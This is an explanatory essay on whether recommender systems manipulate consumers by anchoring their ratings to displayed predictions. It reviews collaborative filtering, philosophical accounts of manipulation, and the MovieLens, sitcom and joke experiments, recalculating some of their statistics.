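# Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences? Anchoring Effects and the Debate over What Counts as Manipulation

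## What the dispute is about

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like items and uses the predictions to choose, rank or label what that person sees. Online shops and film and music streaming services use such systems, and some also show users the predictions. For example, a viewer might read "we think you would give this 4.5 stars" before watching a film and then rate it herself. Experiments have found that people who see a prediction tend to give ratings closer to it than they would have without it. A viewer who would have given the film 3 stars might give it 3.5 after seeing the prediction of 4.5.

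Psychologists call this pull anchoring, and the dispute is over whether it counts as manipulation. The number may be information, much like a friend's tip, that the viewer does well to take into account. Or the service may have influenced her judgement in a way she would object to, possibly to make a sale, in which case "manipulation" seems the right word. The answer depends partly on how the number affects people and partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

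### How a predicted rating is made, and why services show it

Many systems make their forecasts by collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's rating from the ratings that many people have already entered. The item-based version works from relations between items. Its simplest form, according to the review *Recommender Systems* (2012), is a method called Slope One. Lemire and Maclachlan, in *Slope One Predictors for Online Rating-Based Collaborative Filtering*, proposed taking two items, finding the people who rated both, and working out the average difference between the two ratings. Three invented viewers are enough to show it:

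| Viewer | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 4.5 | not yet seen |

Ana gave film B one star less than film A, and Ben gave it two stars less, so B averages 1.5 stars below A. Cara gave film A 4.5 stars, so the system predicts that she will give film B 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. The predictor is f(x) = x + b, where x is Cara's rating of film A and b is the average difference, here −1.5. The calculation uses no information about the plot, cast or quality of the film.

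A fuller method draws on many films at once. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, first compute how similar each pair of items is, by checking whether the people who rated both tended to rate them alike. One of their similarity measures subtracts each person's own average first, so that a harsh rater and a generous one count on the same footing. The system then picks out the films most similar to the target among those the viewer has rated, and averages her ratings of them, giving more weight to the more similar ones:

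P = Σ (s × R) / Σ |s|

Here R is the viewer's rating of a similar film and s is that film's similarity to the target. If Cara gave 3.5 to a film with similarity 0.8 and 2.0 to another with similarity 0.4, her forecast is (0.8 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.0) / (0.8 + 0.4), which is again 3.0.

Sarwar and colleagues distinguish two things a system can do with such results. It can list the items the user should like most, or it can give her a displayed prediction, which is the rating it predicts she will give an item, shown on the same scale she uses for her own ratings. The difference matters to the dispute because a list affects which film Cara picks, while a displayed prediction can also affect the rating she later reports. The prediction is a ready-made answer to the question the service is about to ask her.

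Sites usually show recommendations and predicted ratings because users have too much to choose from. The Carlson School of Management (2015), the business school at the University of Minnesota, credits recommender systems with saving users time and sparing them an overwhelming number of choices. Unlike a bare list, predicted ratings show how much the system predicts a viewer will like the top item compared with the fifth. Shops and streaming services also want users to buy or watch something. Helping users choose well usually serves that aim too, because users abandon a system whose predictions are repeatedly wrong, but the two aims may sometimes conflict.

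Netflix is the best-known example, and it shows how easily people misread these numbers. Business Insider's *Netflix has replaced its 5-star rating system with 'thumbs up, thumbs down'* reported that the stars beside its titles were personal forecasts from the beginning, but many users took them for an average of everyone's ratings, according to MacRumors (2017). In April 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and put beside each title a percentage that its *Goodbye stars hello thumbs* describes as a prediction of what the viewer may enjoy. A viewer who reads "4.5 stars" as other users' average rating has a false belief about the number even when the forecast is good, which raises the question of who is at fault.

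After Cara watches film B, her rating is added to the table. Suppose the service showed her a forecast of 4.5 instead of 3.0, and this led her to rate the film 3.5 instead of 3.0. The gap between her ratings of films A and B is then 1 star instead of 1.5. The average gap across the three viewers shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.33, so the next person who gave film A 4.5 stars gets a forecast for film B of about 3.17 instead of 3.0. The number shown to Cara has slightly inflated a stranger's forecast. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, call this contamination of the system's inputs, and they warn that it leaves the system with an inaccurate picture of what its users like.

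### Anchoring

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group whose number was 10 and 45 per cent in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

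An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a judgement and that shifts the judgement towards it. The anchoring effect is the measured shift. In the wheel experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so each extra point in the anchor went with roughly a third of a point in the answer.

The same article contains a second, less famous demonstration. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order; the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough. On this account, the starting value came from the students' own calculation.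 Anchoring can therefore occur without an influencer, so showing that a displayed prediction anchors people does not by itself show that anyone has manipulated them.

The wheel was random, and participants could see that it was, so it gave them no reason to revise their estimates. The star rating Cara sees is a forecast computed from her own past ratings, so it does carry some evidence about her taste. If she leans towards it, she may be making the same mistake as the participants who saw the wheel, or she may be reasonably taking the evidence into account, and we can't tell which from her rating alone.

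The United Nations question also differs in having a correct answer. Most anchoring research has used such questions, so the experimenter can measure how far the anchor moved people's answers from the truth. No one can look up how much Cara liked film B. One could treat the rating she would have given with a blank screen as the true one and count any departure from it as distortion. That works if she already had a settled opinion, but less well if hers is a constructed preference, one she forms only when asked or when she has to choose.

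Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, observe that anchoring is robust in the classic tasks but that studies of preferences have given inconsistent results. The wheel-of-fortune experiment therefore shows only that an effect on film ratings is plausible, and the case for that effect has to rest on experiments with ratings.

### Manipulation, and two questions about it

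Philosophers usually introduce manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons, as when a friend tells Cara that film B shares its director with three films she loves. Coercion uses force, or threats serious enough that giving in is the only reasonable course, as when an employer tells her to rate the company's film five stars or lose her job. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving has run out of reasons to offer Tonya, so he might make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do. When a seller raises a predicted rating, the tactic looks most like exaggeration.

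Contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion helps locate it but doesn't define it. Someone who dresses up for a job interview creates an impression that is poor evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day. This is not rational persuasion, and it is hardly coercion, yet calling it manipulation seems odd. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body raise a similar difficulty. We still need an account of which influences that are neither rational persuasion nor coercion are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the identification question.

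The encyclopedia separates this from the evaluation question, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. In its example, a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator tricks her into revealing where it is. He has manipulated her, but most people would say he acted rightly. Because of cases like this, few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A milder view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Others hold that manipulation is presumed wrong but in some cases is not wrong at all, as seems true when a player misdirects an opponent in a game.

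These positions lead to different conclusions about recommendation. Suppose a service displays a rating of 4.5 to coax Cara into watching a film, and she turns out to love it. If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, she would have nothing to complain about. On the pro tanto view, something still counts against what the service did, and it would have done better to persuade her honestly if it could.

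The more broadly someone defines manipulation, the more innocent behaviour the definition includes, and the harder it is to argue that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. Participants in this debate may be tempted to use a broad definition to show that recommender systems manipulate people, and then rely on a narrow one to condemn the systems.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, which Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang published in 2013, reports three laboratory experiments on displayed predictions. Its abstract describes viewers' ratings as malleable and open to significant influence from the recommendation, and lists "potential strategic behavior" among the implications. The abstract does not define manipulation or use the word. The Carlson School of Management, where Adomavicius worked, later announced that recommender systems "can manipulate consumers'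 preferences". In both places the verb seems to mean little more than "shift", and in that sense the experiments can answer the title's question. Measuring the shift more precisely would not settle whether it is manipulation in the morally charged sense.

### Five cases

The term "recommender systems" covers practices that differ in the respects philosophers argue about, so the five cases below serve as examples. In each, the viewer is Cara, the film is film B, and her data support a forecast of 3.0 stars.

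1. Honest prediction: the system forecasts 3.0 and displays 3.0.
2. Mistaken prediction: the system displays 4.5 because its forecast is wrong, and nobody has tampered with it.
3. Inflated prediction: the system forecasts 3.0, and the seller displays 4.5 to raise sales.
4. Disclosed inflation: the seller does the same as in case 3, but a notice tells users that commercial aims raise the displayed score.
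5. Learned inflation: nobody chose to inflate anything, but a system trained to maximise sales has come to display 4.5.

The mistake in case 2 could be a simple recording error. If the database held a 5 for film B where Ben had entered a 2, the average difference between the two films would be zero and the arithmetic would give Cara 4.5. Case 3 is the one that worries the researchers themselves. In Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Bockstedt suggests that companies could use the anchoring effect to steer customers towards more expensive products.

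Cara sees the same screen in cases 2, 3 and 5, so if the number affects her rating at all, it presumably does so equally in each. An account of manipulation based only on what happens in Cara's mind will therefore have trouble telling these cases apart, while one based on the seller's aims can do so easily. Case 4 has the same number and motive as case 3 and differs only in what Cara is in a position to know. Case 1 contains no falsehood, but seeing 3.0 might still lower the rating of a viewer who would otherwise have given the film 4.

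Case 5 is the hardest to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them on purpose. In Cara's case, the engineers designed the system to increase sales, it tried different scores, and the high ones sold more films. No one at the company decided to show her a score of 4.5, so anyone who calls this manipulation has to explain how manipulation can occur without an intention to manipulate.

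## The experiments on displayed ratings

### Films people had already rated

To measure how far a displayed prediction moves a rating, an experimenter needs an estimate of what the rating would have been without it. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) used people's own earlier ratings as that estimate, in experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built by researchers at the University of Minnesota. In the first experiment, users re-rated films they had rated some time before. Some films appeared with no prediction. Others appeared with a number labelled as the system's prediction, which was actually the user's earlier rating plus or minus one point.

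When users saw no prediction, they mostly gave the same rating again. When the prediction they saw was one point too high, they tended to rate the film higher than before, and when it was one point too low, they tended to rate it lower. Some even switched between negative and positive ratings, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. The films without predictions are important to the design because people are not perfectly consistent. *You Know What You Will Like*, a 2026 study of how well MovieLens users forecast their own ratings, points out that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions. But such inconsistency should scatter ratings in both directions, whereas these changes followed the number on the screen.

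In a second experiment, users rated films they had not rated before. A control group saw the system's real predictions, and other users saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down. Ratings tended towards the displayed number in both conditions. Only the results for skewed predictions are much evidence of influence, since ratings would be close to an accurate prediction even if users ignored it. Users also said they were dissatisfied when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, a leader of the research group, concluded that lying to users can gain a system some influence in the short term but loses their trust in the long term.

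The re-rating experiment may only show that displayed ratings influence people whose memories have faded. Someone who saw a film two years ago may only vaguely remember how much she liked it, so she could rely on a number that looks like a prediction of her opinion. Someone who had just watched the film might ignore the number. Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang designed their experiments to test whether the effect persists when the memory is fresh.

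### One sitcom and an invented number

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), an earlier workshop version of the four researchers' 2013 article, describes three laboratory studies in which people rated something they had just seen or read. It includes detailed tables of results.

In Study 1, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers recruited participants from a paid subject pool and excluded ten who had seen some of the show, which left 206. Participants first rated the shows they knew from a list of 105. Then they watched at least 20 minutes of the episode and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. Most also saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, labeled as coming from a recommender system. The researchers had assigned this rating at random, although a real system could have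 calculated one from the ratings participants had just given.

The researchers also varied two other things. Some participants saw the number before the episode and some saw it afterwards, but always before they gave their own rating. And while most participants read simply that "our recommender system" thought they would give the show that rating, others read that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. These were the mean ratings:

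| When the number appeared | Description of the system | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Ordinary | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | Ordinary | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | Tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

A control group that saw no number gave the episode 3.22 on average. Each group had between 28 and 31 people.

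The gap of 0.70 stars in the top row is a clear anchoring effect. The probability that random assignment alone would produce a gap that large was 0.0035. Ratings within a group had a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of about one star. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size, called Cohen's d, of 0.71, which is conventionally considered medium to large. Participants gave their ratings right after the episode, so faded memory can't explain the result.

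### What the timing result rules out

Adomavicius and colleagues expected the displayed rating to have a stronger effect when people saw it before the episode. They reasoned that an anchor might work by priming, or bringing related thoughts to mind. A viewer who has read "1.5" may watch for weak jokes, find them, and enjoy the episode less. If anchoring worked only in this way, a rating shown after the episode would have no effect.

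People who saw the number after watching the episode also rated the episode differently depending on which number they saw. The gap was 0.55 stars, well beyond what chance would usually produce. The number can't have changed their experience of watching it, so priming before viewing can't be the whole explanation. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably operates while the person is working out a response.

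Priming could still be part of the explanation. The gap was 0.15 stars larger when the number came first, but the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.65 stars in either direction, so a sizeable extra effect from priming could go undetected in groups this small. The timing result also does not show what happens when the number comes last. A viewer might reconsider the episode and decide it was worse than she first thought, or she might keep the same opinion but pick a different number of stars.

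### Does it matter whether people trust the system?

Describing the system as unfinished tests another explanation, that people rely on the displayed prediction because they think it is informative. If they do, the description should weaken the prediction's effect. Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved their estimates towards a number from a wheel of fortune, which they had no reason to trust. If displayed predictions work in the same purely numerical way, the description should make no difference.

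With the tentative description, the gap fell to 0.25 stars and was not statistically significant, meaning that a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The gap with the ordinary description was significant. Adomavicius and colleagues took this as support for the view that perceived reliability matters. In the abstract of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, they likewise describe the effect as "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect".

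This inference doesn't work as it stands. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another do not show that the conditions differ, because two nearly equal gaps can fall on either side of the threshold. The way to find out is to test the difference between the gaps, which is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 stars. The published standard deviations and group sizes are enough to do it. The standard error of a gap, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another, is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is each group's standard deviation and n its size:

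- Ordinary description: √(1.04²/31 + 0.92²/29) = 0.25
- Tentative description: √(1.07²/31 + 0.75²/29) = 0.24
- Difference between the two gaps: √(0.25² + 0.24²) = 0.35

Dividing 0.45 by 0.35 gives a t-value of about 1.3, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 stars, so the data are consistent with both a large effect of trust and no effect.

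The workshop paper also understates the effect under the tentative description. It reports a Cohen's d of 0.16 and calls this less than even a small effect. But dividing the gap of 0.25 by the standard deviation of about 0.93 gives 0.27, and the paper's t-value for this comparison gives the same figure. By the usual convention, 0.27 is a small effect. The error matters because 0.16 makes it easier to believe that the effect had practically disappeared.

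Later slides by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, still list the reliability hypothesis as supported, again on the grounds that the tentative condition showed no significant effect.

The hypothesis may well still be true. Better evidence comes from a music experiment, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025). Participants heard songs with a cue showing whether the system expected them to like or dislike each one. They rated each song from 1 to 9, and after every ten songs they rated how much they trusted the system. A "dislike" cue lowered ratings of songs they actually liked by 0.78 points on average, and a "like" cue raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Because the cue predicted like or dislike rather than a number on the rating scale,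 numerical anchoring alone can't easily explain the shift. Greater trust was also associated with a stronger effect, specifically for "dislike" cues.

Someone who gives less weight to a displayed rating when its source is unreliable is treating the rating at least partly as evidence, so whether trust affects anchoring is relevant to the debate over what counts as manipulation.

### Real forecasts, moved up or down

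The ratings shown to participants in Study 1 were not based on anyone's taste. For Study 2, Adomavicius and colleagues built a working recommender system from the ratings they had collected in Study 1. They compared seven prediction methods and chose item-based collaborative filtering because it was slightly more accurate than the others and much faster. Then 197 new participants rated shows they knew, and the system predicted their ratings for shows they had not seen and picked one for each of them to watch.

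Before watching, one group saw the real forecast, a second saw the forecast plus 1.5 stars, a third saw the forecast minus 1.5 stars, and a fourth saw no forecast. The amount added or subtracted is the perturbation. The system picked only shows with forecasts between 2.5 and 3.5 so that the perturbed number would fit on the scale. A participant in the second group with a forecast of 3.0 would see 4.5, as Cara does when the seller inflates her prediction.

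Participants watched different shows, so the researchers couldn't compare their ratings directly. Instead, they measured rating drift, which is the participant's rating minus the system's unperturbed prediction. If the system predicted 3.0 and the participant gave 3.5, the drift is +0.5, regardless of the rating displayed.

| What participants saw | People | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast plus 1.5 | 51 | +0.40 |
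| Real forecast | 51 | +0.13 |
| No prediction | 48 | +0.14 |
| Forecast minus 1.5 | 47 | −0.12 |

In Study 2, people who saw raised forecasts gave ratings 0.52 stars higher than those who saw lowered ones (Cohen's d = 0.53), so the anchoring effect also occurs with forecasts from a real system. But a seller who wants to inflate ratings would only raise forecasts, so the relevant comparison for that case is between raised and unaltered forecasts. That difference was only 0.27 stars and was not significant even on a one-tailed test, which looks for a shift only in the expected direction. On its own, Study 2 is therefore rather weak evidence that inflated forecasts raise ratings above what unaltered forecasts would produce.

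The researchers also compared the strength of high and low anchors. In Study 1, the low anchor moved ratings significantly away from the control group's, but the high anchor did not. The effects in Study 2 were roughly symmetrical overall. However, the system searched comedies first, in alphabetical order, so about half the participants watched the same comedy. Among them, the raised forecast had a significant effect and the lowered one did not, the opposite of Study 1. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry depends on the show, but this has the same problem as the argument about reliability. Testing the published figures for a difference between the upward and downward pulls gives t-values of about 0.4 for Study 1 and 0.9 for the comedy, so there may be no asymmetry to explain.

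### Why honest forecasts might pull too

Participants who saw the real forecast had almost the same average drift as those who saw nothing, 0.13 against 0.14. These averages can't show that an accurate prediction leaves people's ratings unchanged, or that an honest service has no influence to answer for.

Suppose the system predicts that two viewers will each give a show 3.0 stars. Without seeing the prediction, one would give it 2 stars and the other 4. If seeing the prediction moves each rating a fifth of the way towards it, they give 2.2 and 3.8. Both ratings have changed, but the average is still 3.0. Anchoring raises ratings that would have been below the prediction and lowers those that would have been above it, so the shifts cancel when the predictions are right on average.

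A simple model makes it clearer where to look for the pull. Let w be the weight a viewer gives to the displayed number:

submitted rating = (1 − w) × own rating + w × displayed number

When the displayed number is the real forecast, the drift is (1 − w) × (own rating − forecast), so every disagreement with the system shrinks by the same proportion. The average disagreement in Study 2 was already close to zero, so shrinking it by about a fifth would be impossible to notice. The effect should appear instead in the spread of the drifts, because fewer people would submit ratings far from the forecast.

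The spread did not narrow in Study 2. The standard deviation was 0.94 with no prediction and 0.96 with the real forecast, whereas the model with a weight of 0.17 (the pull per star in that study) implies about 0.78 with the forecast. This is weak evidence against a pull from honest forecasts, because with about fifty people in each group, chance could hide a narrowing of this size, and random variation in how people use the scale would make the narrowing smaller.

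Participants could not tell whether the researchers had altered the prediction they saw. If people move towards a prediction that is 1.5 stars too high, they would probably move towards an unaltered one too. So an unaltered prediction may well pull Cara's rating, but nobody has shown this directly.

### Jokes, and the slope of 0.35

In Study 3, Adomavicius and colleagues tested how the effect depends on the size of the perturbation. Ratings might change in proportion to the displayed number, or they might jump once the number is noticeably high or low. The researchers needed many ratings from each person, so they used 100 jokes from Jester, an online joke recommender whose rating data are public.

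Each of the 61 participants first rated 50 jokes so that the system could predict their ratings of others. They then rated 40 more jokes, each shown with a predicted rating. Ten of the displayed ratings were the system's actual predictions. The researchers had raised or lowered the other thirty by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 stars, with five jokes for each size and direction of change. The 40 jokes appeared in random order.

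| Perturbation | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drift | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

To get the pull per star, divide the gap in drift by the gap between the displayed numbers. For the largest perturbations:

(0.53 − (−0.53)) / (1.5 − (−1.5)) = 1.06 / 3.0 = 0.35

The same calculation gives 0.69 / 2.0 = 0.35 for perturbations of one star and 0.30 / 1.0 = 0.30 for half a star. So each extra star displayed went with about a third of a star in the participant's rating, and the proportion hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. Adomavicius and colleagues fitted a line to each participant's ratings separately and also found an average slope of 0.35, with no significant departure from a straight line. This suggests that no amount of inflation is safe, since a seller who adds only half a star should still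 expect some effect, though a smaller one.

The figures for unperturbed predictions fit the pattern less well. Jokes with genuine predictions had a mean drift of −0.20, almost the same as jokes whose predictions were half a star too low, while jokes with no prediction had a drift of −0.04. These comparisons are weak evidence, however. The researchers added the jokes without predictions only after the first of three laboratory sessions, on a separate screen, and collected only 320 ratings for them, against 610 for jokes with genuine predictions. They also chose the perturbed jokes from particular ranges of predicted ratings so that the altered predictions would fit on the scale. Comparing upward and downward perturbations of the same size avoids these problems, since both sets of jokes came from the same range.

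The effect of the displayed predictions varied widely between participants. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between perturbation and drift, which should be about 0 for someone who ignored the displayed number. The correlations averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. With only forty ratings per person, someone who ignored the numbers could still have a correlation of −0.27. A correlation of 0.87 means that the displayed predictions account for most of the variation in that person's drift. The average slope therefore includes some people whom the predictions hardly affected.

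### How strong is the pull?

In all three studies, the highest and lowest displayed ratings are 3 stars apart, so the results are easy to compare.

| Experiment | Gap in ratings | Pull per displayed star |
|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number before viewing | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number after viewing | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, tentative system | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various shows, real forecasts | 0.52 | 0.17 |
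| Jokes | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The most commonly quoted figure is 0.35. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, gives it as the average shift in ratings for each star of perturbation and reports that the effect holds for films, television shows, songs and jokes. Ratings do seem to move in the direction of the displayed number for all four, but 0.35 is the slope for jokes. For television shows the pull was roughly half to two-thirds as strong, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Study 2, from about 0.04 to 0.30, doesn't include 0.35.

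Later work with jokes gives similar numbers. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues raised or lowered real predicted ratings by one star. Users' ratings differed between the two conditions by 0.45 to 0.80 stars, or 0.22 to 0.40 stars for each star of difference in the prediction, depending on how the screen presented it. Nobody has established why ratings of jokes should be more susceptible than ratings of television shows. Viewers may have more information to judge by after 20 minutes of a show than after reading a joke, or people who have to rate forty jokes in a row may put less thought into each one.

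For Cara, whose forecast is 3.0 and who sees 4.5, the slope from Study 2 implies an average increase of about a quarter of a star, and the slope for jokes implies about half a star. Ratings move in half-star steps, so an average increase of a quarter of a star might mean that half of all viewers raised their rating by one step and the rest didn't change theirs. The effect on any one viewer is modest, but a service with millions of users could still change many ratings.

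The setting of these studies limits how widely their results apply. Participants came from a paid subject pool and received a fixed fee however carefully they rated. On a real site, a careless rating may lead to worse recommendations later. Participants in these studies faced no such consequence, so they may have relied on the displayed number to save effort. Adomavicius and colleagues raise this objection in their review and answer it with experiments in which participants spent money on songs. The MovieLens experiments also partly address it because they took place on a working film site, although the best-documented of them had users rate films from memory.

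Participants in the television studies also did not choose what to watch. Someone at home who picks a film because of its 4.5 stars might be more inclined to agree with the prediction, having acted on it, or more disappointed if the film falls short. The studies did not test shows that participants were expected to love or hate, because Study 1 used a single episode that the control group mildly liked and Study 2 used only middling forecasts.

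Finally, participants in all three studies gave their ratings within minutes of seeing the number, in a single session. Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge in their review that little research exists on whether the shift lasts. A viewer who gave an episode an extra half star because of a displayed prediction may remember it as a better episode a month later, or she may have forgotten the number and returned to her own opinion.

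## The view that a displayed prediction is information

A displayed prediction uses many other people's opinions of a film to forecast how much one viewer will like it. Before Cara watches film B, the forecast is evidence about whether she will like it, and it is sensible for her to change her mind in response. On this view, ratings move towards the prediction because people learn from it. Similarly, someone might take an umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain, and nobody would say that the weather service manipulated him.

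Other people's reactions can be good evidence of how we will react ourselves. *You Know What You Will Like* describes a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues in which a stranger's account of an event helped people predict their own reactions better than details of the event did, although people expected the reverse. Collaborative filtering applies the same idea to thousands of strangers. A viewer who ignores the displayed prediction and relies on the trailer may be making the worse decision.

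Defenders can add that a recommendation is supposed to change what people choose. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) make this point with a simple economic model that compares what a user would choose with and without the recommendation. Suppose Cara plans to watch film C, which she expects to rate 3.5, rather than film D, which she expects to rate 3.0. A prediction of 4.5 for film D raises her expectation to 3.75, so she watches film D instead. If she had still watched film C, the prediction would have been worthless to her, however accurate. In this model a service can't help people choose without influencing them, so evidence of influence alone is not grounds for complaint.

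### Learning as a weighted average

The weighted average that described anchoring in the previous section can also describe learning. A viewer who has her own impression m and sees a prediction p settles on

opinion = w × p + (1 − w) × m

where w is the weight she gives to the prediction.

The right weight depends on how precise each source is. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors, and for a source that is right on average, the variance is the average squared error. If the prediction has error variance V and the impression has error variance U, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the error variance of the combined opinion is w²V + (1 − w)²U. This is smallest when

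w = U / (U + V) = precision of p / (precision of p + precision of m)

So a viewer should weight each source in proportion to its precision. Two equally precise sources should get half the weight each, and a viewer whose own impression is vague should rely more on the prediction.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) applies a version of this formula to average customer ratings. The weight on the average rises with the number of ratings. If a single rating is as uncertain as the buyer's initial opinion, one rating should get a weight of 1/2, and the average of nine ratings should get 9/10. A personal forecast like "we think you would give this 4.5 stars" usually comes without a count, so Cara has to guess how much to trust it.

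The same formula describes anchoring and learning, so the slopes from the experiments are also estimates of w. The joke experiment's slope of 0.35 implies that participants treated the prediction as 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 times as precise as their own impression, as if its typical error were about 1.4 times as large. The slope of 0.17 from the television study that used real forecasts implies a ratio of only 0.20, for which the prediction's typical error would have to be about 2.2 times as large.

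The learning model also implies that ratings should change in proportion to the displayed number, and *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports that they do. But this is weak support for the model, because someone who starts from the displayed number and adjusts part of the way towards her own view would produce the same pattern, even if she had no reason to start there.

### Is the weight reasonable?

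How much weight a displayed prediction deserves depends partly on whether the viewer has seen the film. Before watching, she has little to go on, so half the weight may not be too much for a good forecast. When *You Know What You Will Like* combined MovieLens users' own guesses about unseen films with a well-built forecast, the two received almost equal weights, 0.62 and 0.65. The site's displayed prediction received a small negative weight once the other two were taken into account, so a forecast doesn't deserve trust just because a recommender system produced it.

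In the laboratory studies, though, people were rating something they had just watched or read, which ought to make their own impression much more precise. How much more? The same MovieLens data allow a rough estimate. In 1,444 cases where users rated a film twice, a median of three years apart, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. If each rating is a stable liking plus random noise, the noise makes up about 14 per cent of the variance in ratings. The most accurate machine forecast left 66 per cent of the variance in later ratings unexplained. Of that, 14 points would be noise in the ratings themselves, leaving 52 points for the forecast's own errors. The formula then gives

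w = 14 / (14 + 52) = 0.21

This is close to the pull for television shows, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 under the ordinary description of the system. The slope for jokes, 0.35, looks too high. A forecast of the same quality would justify it only if the correlation between people's repeat ratings of jokes were as low as about 0.77, which is possible but would need evidence.

The estimate probably favours the defence. Tastes can change in three years, so some of the noise in the calculation may be real changes of mind, and an impression formed a minute ago would then deserve more weight than it has in the formula. Adomavicius and colleagues built their television forecasts from a few hundred people's ratings, while the MovieLens models used about 33 million ratings, so the television forecasts were probably less accurate. The two MovieLens figures also come from different sets of films. Still,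 the calculation is enough to reject the idea that any pull after viewing must be irrational, because people are inconsistent enough about their own tastes that an outside forecast could help them a little.

### Recommendations on a site that sells nothing

If predictions inform users, they should change what users expect of a film, not just draw attention to it, and the change should be largest when users are unsure. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a study run on MovieLens over six months in 2021, with 1,006 users in the main analysis. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

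For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the list into sets of three neighbouring films. From each set, they randomly assigned one film to be available for recommendation, one to an exposure-only group and one to a control group. The three groups therefore contained films that the user was about equally likely to enjoy. Recommended films could appear in the "top picks" row of the homepage, with their predicted ratings. Exposure-only films appeared in surveys, which showed the title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give and how sure they were. The surveys made users think about a film without showing them its predicted rating.

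Users watched 1.2 per cent of the control films. Exposure raised this by 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8, so users watched about 3.2 per cent of recommended films. (The 1.8 points are described as a rise over the control group in the paper's introduction, but as a rise on top of exposure in its table of results and the accompanying discussion.) These figures rely on users' reports of what they had watched and when. They are a better guide than counts of new ratings, because a new rating may be for a film the user saw years ago and remembered only when the survey mentioned it. In those counts, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3, which makes exposure look far more important.

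The evidence about beliefs is more mixed. On average, recommending a film did not bring a user's expected rating significantly closer to the prediction; it did so only for users who had been unsure. For the least certain users, the estimates imply that the gap between expectation and prediction shrank by about 0.06 stars more than it would have without a recommendation. The weighted average predicts this pattern, but the shift is tiny.

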